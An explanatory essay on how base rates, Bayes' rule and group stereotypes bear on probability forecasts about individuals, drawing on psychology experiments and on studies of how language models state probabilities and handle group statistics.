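# Language models, base rates and stereotypes in forecasts of life outcomes

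## When is a forecast about a person at odds with a base rate?

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a stated population. If 10% of a country's workers lose their job in a given year, the base rate of job loss is 10%, and that is also the sensible forecast for a worker we know nothing else about. People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, how likely a patient is to have a disease, an applicant to do well in a job, or a defendant to be arrested again. The question may mention the person's sex, age or ethnicity, and it may include a statistic. The answer may follow from that statistic, or it may shift towards common beliefs about the group.

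Even a small drift can matter. Suppose a lender demands extra security from any borrower whose yearly risk of losing their job is above 15%, and the true risk is 12% in one group and 8% in another. Group membership alone puts nobody above the threshold, but a model that estimates the two risks at 18% and 6% puts every member of the first group above it. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) observe in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that employers may be similarly tempted to give a model a CV and ask for the odds of good performance. Applicants who look the same on paper will perform differently, so an honest answer has to be a probability.

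### How a language model arrives at a probability

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats the process. These are probabilities of words. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, showed that such probabilities can differ greatly from the probabilities of events. They told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model, both from the spring of 2025, to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Each model answered "heads" ten times out of ten, with a token probability of almost exactly 1. Calling the coin fair in the prompt made almost no difference.

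Researchers usually get a probability from a model in one of three ways. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes them as ways to measure a model's confidence in an answer. Researchers can ask the model to state the probability in words or as a number. They can read the token probabilities of the possible answers, such as A and B in a multiple-choice question. Or they can repeat the question many times and count how often the answers agree.

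The method used to get a forecast from a model changes the result. Cruz and colleagues gave 17 models descriptions of respondents to a US census survey and asked, for instance, whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the researchers read the forecasts from the token probabilities of the two options, the instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, were far too confident. When the researchers asked for a number instead, those models' forecasts were much closer to the true frequencies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but a reader of any later study still needs to know which method it used.

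Forecasts expressed in words, such as "unlikely", are the hardest to interpret. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which examines how models turn such expressions into numbers, cites earlier work in which models gave the same expression a higher value when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. This complicates tests of stereotypes, because the belief being tested can change how a model interprets the words used to measure it.

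The probabilities that recent models state also have quirks. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 configurations (a model with its settings), including gpt-6.1-sol, claude-sonnet-5.5 and gemini-3.8-flash, for the probability of a statement about an everyday scene. In a separate call, Jhang asked for the probability again after adding a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 configurations, the probability moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the added sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Single estimates were also often near the ends of the scale, and asking for five weighted estimates instead cut the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Jhang supplied no base rates, and the data establish only the direction in which the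 probability should change, so they can't show whether the models moved too far or not far enough. They do show that a gap of a few points between two groups means little unless the wording was the same for both.

### What a stated rate does and does not fix

In an imaginary example, two groups of workers, A and B, are the same size. Every year, 12% of the workers in group A and 8% of those in group B lose their jobs. These are group base rates, and the rate for all workers together is 10%.

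In the simplest case, the prompt states that an outcome occurs for 12% of group A and 8% of group B, then asks how likely it is for one person, giving no detail except the person's group. The right answer is 12% for a member of A and 8% for a member of B. Answers of 18% and 6% exaggerate the difference between the groups from 4 percentage points to 12.

Whether the exaggeration follows a stereotype depends on what people believe about the group. A stereotype is a widely shared belief, accurate or not, that links a social group to a trait or outcome. The definition includes accurate beliefs because one that made every stereotype false would assume an answer to how stereotypes relate to real differences. If many people believe that members of A cannot hold down a job, then 18% and 6% are a stereotype-consistent departure, meaning that they differ from the forecasts the stated information warrants,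 in the direction of the stereotype. If people hold no such belief about A, the same two answers are merely wrong. Answers of 10% and 10% would also be wrong, but in the direction of treating the groups as alike.

Now suppose the prompt gives only the overall rate of 10%. A model that answers 12% for A and 8% for B has departed from the one figure in front of it, and it is right both times. The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size, a relation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) lists under the name "mixing":

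P(job loss) = P(A) × P(job loss given A) + P(B) × P(job loss given B) = 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.10

If two groups are the same size, an overall rate of 10% is consistent with many pairs of group rates, such as 12% and 8%, 15% and 5%, or 10% for both. The training text may well have contained the true group rates, and a forecast that uses them is more accurate than one that does not. If the true rates differ, an auditor who counted every departure from 10% as bias would mark down the correct pair and pass a forecast of 10% for both groups. The overall rate does rule out some pairs. For example, 18% and 6% average to 12%, so they cannot both be right. But 15% and 5% do average to 10%, so to recognise them as exaggerated the auditor needs the true group rates from outside the prompt.

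Whether a forecast is at odds with a base rate therefore depends on which population the rate describes. In medical diagnosis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the relevant base rate is the frequency of a disorder in the most relevant sub-population to which the patient belongs. If all we know about a person is that they belong to A, that sub-population is A. Cruz and colleagues told their models that the people described were US residents surveyed in 2018, because one set of forecasts generally cannot fit several populations.

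Another mistake is to confuse the probability of the outcome given the group with the probability of the group given the outcome. If 120 of 1,000 workers in group A and 80 of 1,000 in group B lose their jobs, members of A make up 60% of those who lose their jobs, but the risk for a member of A is still 12%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example. Of roughly 16.6 million Americans aged 75 or over at the start of 2000, about 1.36 million, or 8.2%, died that year. They made up 57% of all deaths. Using 57% as an old person's risk of dying would overstate that risk about sevenfold.

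A group's share of cases also depends on its size, unlike its members' risk. If B were nine times the size of A, with the rates unchanged, A would account for only 14% of job losses, and a careless reader might conclude that its members were at lower risk. People make this mistake even when other people's money is at stake. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports experiments with 9,002 participants in all. Some learned the true gender make-up of the top performers in a mostly male pool of candidates and became less likely to hire women, although the men and women in the pool performed equally well.

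If the only figure in a prompt is that 60% of cases are in group A, the reader can't calculate the probability that a member of A is a case. That also requires the overall rate and the group's share of the population. If the overall rate is 10% and half the population is in A, the probability is 0.60 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.12.

### Checking forecasts against what happens

Nobody can check a 12% forecast against one worker's outcome, because the worker either keeps the job or loses it. But many forecasts can be checked together. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the outcome. Cruz and colleagues write this condition as P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r, where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs and r is any score the model gives.

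The requirement is weaker than it sounds. A model that answers 10% for every worker in the example satisfies it, since 10% of all workers do lose their job, and yet such a model cannot tell any worker from any other. Within-group calibration asks for the same agreement inside each group separately. There the flat forecast fails, because the workers with a score of 10% lose their job 12% of the time in A and 8% of the time in B. The pair 12% and 8% passes, and 18% and 6% fails in both groups. (Within-group calibration is also one of several standards of fairness, which can conflict.)

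### Adding facts about the person

Most real questions contain more than a group label. Suppose the prompt states both group rates and adds that the worker's employer has just reported a heavy loss. Suppose also that 60% of the workers who go on to lose their job have such an employer, against 20% of those who keep it. The fact is three times as common among people who have the outcome as among those who do not, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its absence:

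new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds for A are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136. Tripling them gives 0.409, and dividing that by 1.409 gives a probability of 29%. The same steps give 21% for B. A head count gives the same result for A. Among 1,000 workers, 72 of the 120 who lose their job have a loss-making employer, as do 176 of the 880 who keep it. So 72 of the 248 workers with a loss-making employer lose their job, which is 29%.

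The gap between the groups has doubled from 4 points to 8 without any bias, so an auditor who compared percentage points would wrongly conclude that the forecasts exaggerate the difference. Comparing log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), avoids this error. Because evidence multiplies the odds, it adds to their logarithm. The new fact therefore adds ln 3, about 1.10, to both forecasts on this scale, and the distance between them doesn't change.

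| What the prompt contains | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Gap in points | Log-odds for A | Log-odds for B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group rates only | 12% | 8% | 4 | −1.99 | −2.44 | 0.45 |
| Group rates and a fact with likelihood ratio 3 | 29.0% | 20.7% | 8.3 | −0.89 | −1.34 | 0.45 |

All this assumes that the fact is equally strong evidence in both groups, which it may not be. If a loss-making employer were a stronger warning sign for workers in B, with a likelihood ratio of 4.7, the right forecast would be 29% for both groups. Anyone writing a test that supplies individual facts has to specify how strong the evidence is in each group, or at least that it is equally strong in both.

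Two workers with the same employer and the same record can thus get different forecasts, and many people find that objectionable. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) consider a man and a woman who have each performed surgery, and ask which is more likely to be a doctor. Performing surgery is strong evidence of being a doctor but not proof, because some nurses carry out minor operations such as removing skin cancers. Since more doctors are men, Bayes' rule favours the man. But on the principle that people who did the same thing deserve the same judgement, neither should be judged more likely to be a doctor. Calculation doesn't settle which principle to follow, though the law sometimes does. Cao and colleagues note that it is illegal to use group membership to assess guilt in criminal trials, so a court may be barred from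 using a forecast even when the information fully warrants it.

### When the facts settle the matter

Some facts about a person make the group's base rate irrelevant. If the worker's employer shut down last month and dismissed everyone, the probability of job loss is 100% for both A and B. No worker who kept a job has that fact on file, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the starting odds don't affect the result.

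A fact about a person can make the group's base rate irrelevant without making the outcome certain. Suppose the employer will dismiss 30 of its 100 staff and will draw the names by lot. Each of them then has a 30% risk, whatever their group, because the lottery takes no account of anything that made job loss more common in A. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since the fact has a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 in A and 4.9 in B, which brings both forecasts to 30%. In such cases the accurate forecast also treats the two groups equally, and a model that still gives the member of A a higher risk has made a clear error.

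It can be hard to say whether a fact is decisive or merely strong. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave a version of the surgery question to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. The prompts described a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and stated no base rates. The models estimated who was the doctor, then estimated again after learning that the man (or, in other sessions, the woman) had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, and in at least 99% of trials they put the figure for nurses at exactly zero. If no nurses perform surgery, whoever operated is the doctor, and the person's sex should not affect the estimate.

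The answers were not always consistent with the premise. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it estimated the percentages first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o also tended to answer below the figure its own estimates implied. Most human participants in the original experiment accepted that some nurses perform surgery, so a moderate gap between their answers for the man and the woman was correct, but any gap is a mistake for a forecaster who estimates that no nurses do.

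## How do people combine base rates with what they know of a person?

Many tests of language models copy problems that psychologists first gave to people. The best known is the lawyer-engineer problem. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 171 participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. For about half the participants, the group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and for the rest it consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who ignores politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

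Nobody knows exactly how strongly a taste for puzzles points to engineering, but the design makes that unnecessary. Whatever the likelihood ratio of a description is, it is the same for both groups of participants, so it cancels when we compare their odds:

(70/30 × likelihood ratio) / (30/70 × likelihood ratio) = 5.44

A participant who would answer 50% when there are 30 engineers should therefore answer 84% when there are 70. The actual answers averaged 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

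Participants who had no description used the base rates correctly, answering 30% and 70%. But Kahneman and Tversky also included a description of a man called Dick, written to be uninformative about his profession. It described him as able, motivated and popular with colleagues. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the right answers are still 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge by how closely a description resembles their picture of an engineer, and that even a worthless description can lead them to ignore the base rate. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

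### The problem fifty years later

Later accounts stated the finding more strongly than the original did. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman) described the two groups' judgments as "essentially the same", and later researchers have taken the original result to be no difference at all. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of survey answers and repeated classic experiments, put the question about Jack to 2,058 people in the United States. The average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 52% and 71%.

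So these participants used the base rate, but not enough. If 52% is right with 30 engineers, Bayes' rule gives 86% with 70. The log-odds scale lets us compare how far each set of answers moved with how far it should have moved.

| Answers | 30 engineers | 70 engineers | Gap in log-odds | Share of the correct gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description (correct) | 30% | 70% | 1.69 | 100% |
| 1973, average of five descriptions | 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 12% |
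| 2025, Jack | 52% | 68% | 0.67 | 39% |
| 2025, Jack, second time | 52% | 71% | 0.79 | 46% |

The shares are rough because they come from average answers and the 1973 row mixes five descriptions. They still suggest that a language model whose answers moved by half the correct amount would do about as well as the people in the 2025 sample, and much better than those in the original experiment.

### Does neglect depend on the wording?

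Some psychologists had doubted the general claim long before the replication. *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates, though how much depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned the rates from experience, when they can think of them as counts, and when the rates are reliable and more informative than the description. Koehler also objected to judging people by Bayes' rule without checking that its assumptions held. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary on the review, found the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

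In the lawyer-engineer problem, the figure of 30 in 100 is the right starting point only if the description was drawn at random. A participant who suspects that the experimenters picked an interesting case has reason to discount that figure. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, therefore reused the problem to ask whether base-rate neglect is general or depends on how people picture the task.

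The wording of a problem can even reverse the error. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave two groups of participants problems with the same numbers. One group read about a computer that picks urn A 25% of the time and urn B 75% of the time, then draws a ball from the chosen urn. Green balls make up 80% of urn A and 20% of urn B. The group had to estimate how likely it was that a green ball came from urn A. The other group read about a hit-and-run by a taxi in a city where 25% of the taxis are green and 75% are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi was green.

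The correct answer is 57% in both cases. With urns, many participants gave the base rate of 25%, and others gave 50% or 80%, so the average of 52% was slightly too low. With taxis, many more gave the witness's accuracy, 80%, and the average was too high. Hardly anyone in either case combined the 25% and the 80%. Bordalo and colleagues argue that people use whichever feature of the problem draws their attention, and that a witness's report draws more attention than the colour of a ball.

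Counting makes the taxi problem much easier. Of 100 taxis, 25 are green, and the witness would call 20 of those green. The other 75 are blue, and the witness would wrongly call 15 of them green. So the witness would call 35 taxis green, and 20 of those, or 57%, really are. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that people appear worse at such problems than they are because researchers state them in percentages, which make the calculation longer.

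Counts help, though less than this argument might suggest. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, 20% of answers were correct with percentages and 39% with counts. In the three online studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences*, every problem used counts, and only 14% to 17% of answers were correct. Bordalo and colleagues found that when the question left out the alternative explanation, many people just multiplied the base rate by the likelihood, which would give 20% in the taxi example.

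Koehler was therefore right that people, on average, do not ignore base rates. But they still fall short even in the format meant to help them, and the size of the shortfall varies with the wording of the problem. A language model's result on one version of a problem may likewise not hold for other versions.

### Different people make different errors

The average answer in a study can describe almost none of its participants. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested people on a wider range of problems than usual and modelled each participant separately. They found that one group almost entirely ignored the base rate and another almost entirely accounted for it.

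To see how people weigh a stereotype against a base rate, researchers need to vary the strength of both. Varying the base rate is easy. To measure the strength of stereotypes, Beucler, Purcell and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*, asked a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well each of 66 adjectives fits the typical member of each of 58 groups, mostly occupations. They divided the ratings by 100 and treated them as the probability of the trait in each group. Their measure of a stereotype's strength was the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' probabilities.

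Suppose "nerdy" scores 80 for computer programmers and 10 for construction workers. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is 2.08. If a sample contains 50 programmers and 950 construction workers, the odds that a nerdy person drawn from it is a programmer are 8 × 50/950, which is a probability of 30%. With 150 programmers and 850 construction workers, the probability is 59%. "Programmer" is therefore the right choice only in the second sample, although the stereotype is equally strong in both.

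This calculation takes the ratings at face value, but a rating of 80 does not mean that 80% of programmers are nerdy. The ratings are better evidence of what people believe, since they correlated at 0.88 with the average ratings of 50 North American participants. The method produced 109,098 items, each made up of two groups and an adjective. It also gave log ratios from 0.02 to 2.17 for 88 items from an older, widely used set. Beucler and colleagues predicted that 51% of people would choose the answer that fits the stereotype for the weakest item (is a helpful person a consultant or an aerobics instructor?) and 94% for the strongest (is a loud person a high school coach or a librarian?). A test built from a handful of such items can therefore make base-rate neglect look rare or common, depending on which ones it includes.

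Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, sorted 151 people, who had each solved 240 of the new problems, by how much weight they gave the stereotype and the base rate. About 54% mainly followed the stereotype, 17% mainly followed the base rate, and 28% balanced the two. In the model they fitted, a person accumulates a weighted sum of both kinds of evidence until there is enough to decide. The model predicts that strongly biased people gain little from thinking longer, because they give the base rate almost no weight. Participants had to answer quickly, so the percentages may not hold for people who have time to calculate.

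### When the group's base rate should no longer count

The problems so far included the base rate. People also have their own beliefs about base rates, including rates for men and women. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) told 574 volunteers that one of two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, was a doctor and the other a nurse, without giving any base rates. When asked who was the doctor, most participants said the two were equally likely.

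The same people also took an Implicit Association Test, which infers from sorting speed how strongly a person links two ideas. Most linked Jonathan with "doctor", with an average score of −0.43 (zero is neutral). Some participants then learned that Elizabeth was the doctor. When asked again, they gave the right answer, but their average test score was −0.20, still linking Jonathan with "doctor". Two more experiments, one using the invented names Lapper and Affina, had the same result. In a fourth, both people were men, and the test scores matched the facts regardless of which man was the scientist and which was the artist.

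The test measures associations, not forecasts, and Cao and Banaji did not claim that the scores follow or violate Bayes' rule. When asked directly, participants got the facts right.

In 2017 the same laboratory found a related error in direct answers. Participants read about a charity that chooses its guests solely by profession, so doctors are likely to be invited and nurses are not. Because more doctors are men, a man is more likely to be invited if we know only his sex, but sex is irrelevant once we know the profession. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated a male doctor's chance of an invitation at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. For nurses the order was reversed, with 3.70 for a man and 5.58 for a woman.

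The researchers called this base rate intrusion. It also occurred with race, nationality and age. In a parallel story about a factory that keeps unbroken spoons, participants misused irrelevant information in a different way, marking down plastic spoons whether or not the spoons were broken.

The charity story had included statements that men were more likely to be doctors and that more men would receive invitations. The gap between the sexes nearly vanished when the researchers removed both statements and also identified each candidate as a particular individual. Male nurses then scored 4.46 and female nurses 4.61, while male doctors scored 5.76 and female doctors 5.51. Making only one or two of these changes reduced the gap less. Mentioning a group statistic can thus encourage people to use it where it doesn't apply, which is a problem for efforts to reduce stereotyping by supplying statistics.

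### Neglect and intrusion are different errors

Neglect means giving too little weight to a base rate stated in the question. Intrusion means giving weight to a group's base rate, which the question may not mention, after the facts have made it irrelevant. Both can produce stereotyped answers. In the lawyer-engineer problem, the stereotype comes from the description. Jack's puzzles suggest that he is an engineer, but only 30 in 100 of the group are engineers, so people who neglect the base rate follow the stereotype. With doctors and nurses, the stereotype agrees with the group's base rate, so people follow the stereotype when they keep using a rate that no longer applies.

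In the earlier example of the employer who dismisses staff by lot, if 10 of the 100 must go, everyone's chance of dismissal is 10%. A forecaster who says 12% for a member of group A and 8% for a member of group B is repeating the groups' yearly rates. Changing the number of dismissals to 30 shows which error the forecaster is making. If the answers stay at 12% and 8%, the forecaster is neglecting the stated rate. If they rise to about 35% and 25%, the forecaster is using the stated rate but letting the group rates intrude. Advice to pay more attention to base rates would help with neglect but could make intrusion worse.

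### Using a base rate and condemning others for it

Sometimes a group base rate should affect the answer even though the question doesn't state it, as in the surgery question of Cao and colleagues. They asked 199 people whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor, and 93% chose "equally likely". The participants then rated a statement by a "person X", who had said that the man was more likely, as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent.

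In another experiment, participants had 30 cents to share with person X. They gave X an average of 10 cents if X had called the two equally likely, and 4 cents if X had called the man more likely.

A further 896 people gave probabilities instead of choosing a statement. They first estimated how likely the man and the woman at a hospital were to be the doctor, then learned what one of them had done and estimated again. When that person had performed surgery, the average estimate was 86.4% for the man and 78.0% for the woman. Participants' own estimates of the base rates, and of how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, implied 87.7% and 72.2%. The gap was about 8 points where their own beliefs warranted about 15, so by that standard they used the group's base rate too little. Those beliefs may themselves have been inaccurate, since stereotypes may exaggerate the real differences between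 groups.

Of 348 people who gave probabilities about a pilot and later judged a statement about a doctor, 71% relied on sex in their own estimates but chose "equally likely" when offered the statements. Disapproval was weaker when the question concerned a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. At least a third of participants then agreed that the man was more likely, and they rated person X close to neutral. The share of men is about the same among butchers as among doctors, so the size of the base rate cannot explain the difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the job and the strength of norms about equality may matter.

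They also offer an interpretation in which nobody is inconsistent. A sexist and a statistician might both say that the man is more likely to be the doctor. If participants think sexists are more common than statisticians, their low opinion of person X itself relies on a base rate.

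## Do stereotypes exaggerate real differences between groups?

Cao and colleagues judged their participants' answers about surgeons against the participants' own beliefs about how many doctors are men. If such beliefs exaggerate the real difference between the sexes, a person can reason correctly from them and still give a stereotyped forecast. Social scientists disagree about how often that happens. Economists who study statistical discrimination, the use of group averages to judge individuals, have traditionally assumed that people know the averages. In one sociological tradition, stereotypes are seen as false and derogatory beliefs that grow out of prejudice. The kernel-of-truth hypothesis lies between these views and says that stereotypes exaggerate real group differences. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) turned this hypothesis into a mathematical model that gives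 numerical predictions.

### What comes to mind about a group

Stereotypes can exaggerate real differences between groups, as in the belief that people in Florida are old. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age group is 19 to 44. But Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65, so old people come to mind first. Similarly, only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but people think of the Irish as red-haired because red hair is even rarer elsewhere.

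Bordalo and colleagues measure this with a ratio that they call representativeness, following Kahneman and Tversky:

representativeness of a trait for group A = P(trait given A) / P(trait given the comparison group)

In the job-loss example, 12% of group A and 8% of group B lose their jobs each year. Group A's ratio is 0.12/0.08, or 1.5, for losing a job and 0.88/0.92, or 0.96, for keeping one. Job loss is therefore the representative outcome for A, even though 88% of its members keep their jobs. In the model, people have the correct figures in memory, but they recall outcomes with a high ratio more easily and so give them too much weight.

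### From real rates to exaggerated ones

When the two groups are nearly alike, a simple formula approximates the result:

believed average for A = (1 + g) × true average for A − g × true average for B

Here g is a positive number that measures the strength of the distortion. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the average is the rate. With g = 0.5, the belief about A is 1.5 × 12% − 0.5 × 8%, or 14%, and the belief about B is 1.5 × 8% − 0.5 × 12%, or 6%. The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 8. In general, it grows by a factor of 1 + 2g.

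The approximation can give impossible values when the groups differ a lot. If the rates were 12% and 2%, it would give the second group a risk of −3%. One exact version in the paper avoids this. It multiplies the true probability of each outcome by its representativeness raised to a power s, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With s = 1, job loss in A gets a weight of 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18, and keeping a job gets 0.88 × 0.957 = 0.842. The believed risk is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.842), or 17.6%. The same steps give 5.3% for B.

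The calculation is simpler in log-odds:

believed log-odds for A = true log-odds for A + s × (true log-odds for A − true log-odds for B)

The belief about B moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the log-odds gap between the groups grows by a factor of exactly 1 + 2s. When s = 1, the gap triples. The number by which a forecaster multiplies this gap is the amplification factor.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
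|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 12% | 8% | 4 | 0.45 |
| Simple formula, g = 0.5 | 14% | 6% | 8 | 0.94 |
| Exact version, s = 0.5 | 14.6% | 6.5% | 8 | 0.90 |
| Exact version, s = 1 | 17.6% | 5.3% | 12 | 1.35 |

If the groups are the same size, the simple formula leaves the average forecast at 10%, while the exact version with s = 1 raises it to 11.4%.

The exaggeration is largest, relative to the true rate, when an outcome is rare. If the true rates were 52% and 48%, the exact version with s = 1 would turn them into 56% and 44%. The gap again grows from 4 points to 12, but 56% overstates a risk of 52% by less than a tenth, while 17.6% overstates a risk of 12% by nearly half. Many of the outcomes people most want to forecast, such as serious illness or arrest, are rare in every group.

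Beliefs about a group also depend on which group it is compared with. When A is compared with a group C in which 15% lose their jobs, keeping a job becomes the representative outcome for A, and the believed risk for A falls to 9.5%, although A's actual rate has not changed. If two groups have identical rates, every ratio is 1 and the model predicts no distortion.

The model could also explain base-rate neglect. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The correct probability of disease after a positive result is 49%. If we treat people who test positive and those who test negative as two groups, disease is extremely representative of the first, and even s = 0.5 raises the believed probability to 93%.

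### Tests with T-shirts and political opinions

To test whether the comparison group matters, Bordalo and colleagues showed 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix. For the others, the boys wore blue instead of green, which made green distinctive of girls and blue distinctive of boys. (The colours varied between participants.) After a few unrelated questions, participants said which colour was most common in each group. When the groups matched, 35% wrongly named the less common colour, compared with 46% when that colour was distinctive. Participants who saw the distinctive colours also remembered, on average, 0.72 fewer shirts of the more common colour than of the distinctive one, when in fact there was one more.

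Results varied in the other experiments of this kind. Across all the designs with unordered categories, such as colours, the effect was 9.3 percentage points among 741 participants and went in the predicted direction in five of six samples. In designs with ordered categories, the effect was the same size but less certain, and it appeared in only three of five samples.

The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from two surveys about politics. One asked 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives in the United States for their views on 45 moral questions, and for their guesses about the views of the typical liberal or conservative. The other, a national election survey, covered more than 20,000 people between 1964 and 2012 and provided 66 comparisons on ten issues. People overestimated the difference between the two sides in 109 of the 111 comparisons, by an average of 0.62 points on scales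 of six or seven points. For example, conservatives rated the importance of caring for someone weak or vulnerable at 4.21 on average, but people guessed 3.15.

These data support the direction of the effect better than they support the formula. Under the formula, the belief about conservatives is a weighted sum of the two groups' true averages, with a weight above 1 for conservatives, a negative weight for liberals, and a total weight of 1. Pooling both surveys, Bordalo and colleagues estimated weights of 0.96 on conservatives' average and −0.58 on liberals' for beliefs about conservatives. For beliefs about liberals, the weights were 0.73 on liberals' average and −0.25 on conservatives'. Beliefs do shift away from the other side's average, as the model predicts, but each pair of weights adds up to less than 0.5, so they can't be used to estimate g. The election survey also asked where the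 Democratic and Republican parties stood, but the answers were compared with the positions of people who called themselves liberal or conservative, who are not quite the same groups. A position on a scale is also different from a risk of losing a job. The values of g and s in the table are only illustrative and were not measured.

### How accurate are stereotypes?

Lee Jussim, a psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that researchers have exaggerated the inaccuracy of stereotypes. His summary of the evidence for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, counts more than 50 studies that compared beliefs about groups with data. These studies typically measure accuracy by correlating the beliefs with the data across a list of traits or groups. Nearly all the correlations exceed 0.50 when beliefs are averaged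 over many people, and about half do when the beliefs are one person's. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2017), which summarises Jussim's book, adds that errors and biases in judging people are real but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting".

But beliefs can correlate highly with real differences and still exaggerate them. Suppose the true gaps between two groups on three outcomes are 2, 4 and 10 points, and people believe they are 4, 8 and 20. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every belief is double the truth. Detecting this requires a discrepancy score, which is the belief minus the true value. In the chapter *Pervasive Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim reviews both kinds of evidence and still concludes that accuracy is among the largest effects in the field. Jussim and colleagues (2018) grant in *Unasked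 Questions* that not all stereotypes are accurate.

Critics have mostly attacked the concept of accuracy. Quillette's *Are Stereotypes Accurate* (2016) quotes a 2009 textbook on whether a stereotype is accurate if it describes 30%, 50% or 75% of a group. That is a fair question about a sweeping statement such as "Florida residents are elderly", but it has little force against a numerical belief, because a person who thinks that 14% of group A lose their jobs each year is wrong by 2 points. In a related objection, the statistics blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2016) suggested that the claim in *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, by Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein, must depend strongly on the definition of accuracy, though the blogger had not read the paper in detail. A review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall of 57 studies of beliefs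 about men and women partly supports this objection. According to PsyPost's *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude*, the beliefs were often accurate, but their degree of accuracy depended on the criterion.

Studies that test for exaggeration have had mixed results. In their survey of the literature, Bordalo and colleagues found fairly consistent exaggeration in beliefs about age groups and political groups. For race and gender, some studies found exaggeration, some found underestimation and many found rough accuracy. Even on poverty rates by race, one study they cite found roughly accurate beliefs and another found exaggerated ones. They quote the psychologist David Schneider, whose best general summary was that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

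So researchers need to measure whether, and by how much, a stereotype exaggerates the real difference for each group and outcome. Averaging many people's beliefs may also hide much of the error in them, because individual overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

### Stereotypes without a kernel

Some stereotypes don't correspond to any real difference between groups. Stereotypes of national character are the best-known example. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues compared people's beliefs about the typical member of their own culture with personality test results in 49 cultures, and found almost no relation. The kernel-of-truth model can't explain such beliefs, because under it stereotypes never invent or reverse a difference. Prejudice might explain some of them. Bordalo and colleagues accept that hostile stereotypes of historically mistreated groups may fit the sociological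 account, but point out that many stereotypes are flattering and that some change. For example, Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated in the early twentieth century, and as high achievers in the early twenty-first.

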